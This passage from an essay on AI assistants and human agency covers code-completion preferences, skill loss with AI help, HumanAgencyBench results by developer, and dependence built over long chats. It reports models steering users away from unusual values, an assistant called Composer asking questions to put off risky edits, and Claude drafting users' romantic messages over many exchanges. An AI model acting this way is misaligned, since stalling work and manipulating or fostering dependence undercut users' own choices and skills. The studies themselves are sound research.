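This matters where models have strong preferences, such as the one for Flask that Twist and colleagues found. If a model gave Flask a probability above the 0.80 threshold, choosing it would count as routine. The assistant could then learn to fill in Flask for everyone, including a programmer who would have preferred a newer alternative. She might accept the suggestion, even though nothing in the training would reward the assistant for changing her choice.

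Using real people's code would help, but an average over many programmers can still hide an individual's decision. If 90% of people sort customers by name, the assistant may treat sorting by name as obvious. It would then be making that choice for the other 10%, though they could reject the suggestion. Ellis and colleagues note that real-world code differs from contest problems and may need a better way of estimating what is predictable.

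### Skills that go missing

Empowerment depends on what a person can do with the assistant present. Suppose the tenant could write four kinds of letter by himself, which is 2 bits, and the assistant raises this to eight kinds, or 3 bits. A year later he can't write any of them alone. His empowerment with the assistant is still 3 bits, so the measure doesn't reflect the loss of his ability to write them himself.

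Heitzig and Potham suggest building in a chance that the assistant stops working. If it is unavailable 10% of the time, a simple average falls from 2.9 bits to 2.7 over the year. The loss now counts, but how much depends on the failure rate the developer assumes.

Several experiments have found a gap between what people can do with an assistant and what they can do alone. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and according to Anthropic they averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT got higher marks for their code, but only 48% could accurately recall a line of it straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those without it.

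How people use an assistant seems to affect how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained most had asked for explanations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which most of them could pay for hints. The people who improved most had spent more of their time working independently, and the number of hints made no clear difference. In both studies people chose how to use the help, so those who learned more may have differed in other ways.

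Empower could hinder a beginner's learning, because the assistant would fill in the parts that the student needs to practise. A simple loop is routine for an experienced programmer and for a language model, but a student may need to write twenty of them to learn how they work.

### HumanAgencyBench

Empower's assistant only completes code, but the same concern applies to assistants that hold conversations. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chat assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. It covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated user queries for each, all written and screened by GPT-4.1. Another OpenAI model, o3, marks each reply out of 10, deducting points for listed faults. For example, when a statistics student asks for guidance but not the answer, an assistant loses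 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

The researchers tested 25 models released up to August 2025. The table shows each developer's average, as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for a crucial missing detail | 28.4 | 27.4 | 8.9 | 55.9 | 4.0 |
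| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual but harmless value | 25.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement | 44.8 | 45.4 | 22.2 | 50.6 | 25.9 |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life choice to the user | 59.5 | 26.1 | 42.5 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving the answer | 37.3 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 28.0 |
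| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to act as a partner or professional | 56.7 | 15.3 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 27.0 |

These averages mix old and new models. xAI's cover only two models, both from 2025, while Anthropic's cover eight, going back to early 2024. Some scores also changed a lot between versions. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, but its Claude 4 models scored 13% to 24%.

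The value manipulation test comes closest to measuring steering. Its users hold odd preferences, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and face a choice in which following the preference means giving up money or some other ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models, which were the most supportive of agency overall, were also the most likely to push these users towards the conventional option.

Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on 600 of the queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3%. The next best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 39.6%. The models scored on average 30 percentage points higher on deferring important decisions when told to support the user's autonomy than when told to follow requests directly and efficiently.

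The scores depend on contestable views about what supports agency. An assistant loses points for recommending whether to quit a job, even if the user asked it to and would have weighed the recommendation sensibly. The researchers had 468 people mark a sample of replies. o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers advise developers against treating the scores as a target.

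### Influence over many replies

HumanAgencyBench examines one reply at a time, so it can miss habits that look good in a single reply but do harm over a whole conversation. Every query in its clarifying questions test leaves out something important, so an assistant that always asked a relevant question would do well. Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits might have earned a high score. The test would also need clear requests, and enough further turns to show whether the assistant did the work, to catch that habit.

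Reliance can also build up through requests that each look ordinary. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges in which Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. The users kept coming back for the next message. They could have rejected any draft, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that the final say over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over what is done.

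Sturgeon and colleagues recommend extending their method to longer conversations, with simulated users and judges that read the whole exchange. Such a test could have the simulated user change her mind after twenty turns, to see whether the assistant follows her new direction or keeps returning to the old one. But a simulated user can't lose a skill the way a person does, so measuring skill loss would still require real people, who would finish by doing a task without the assistant.
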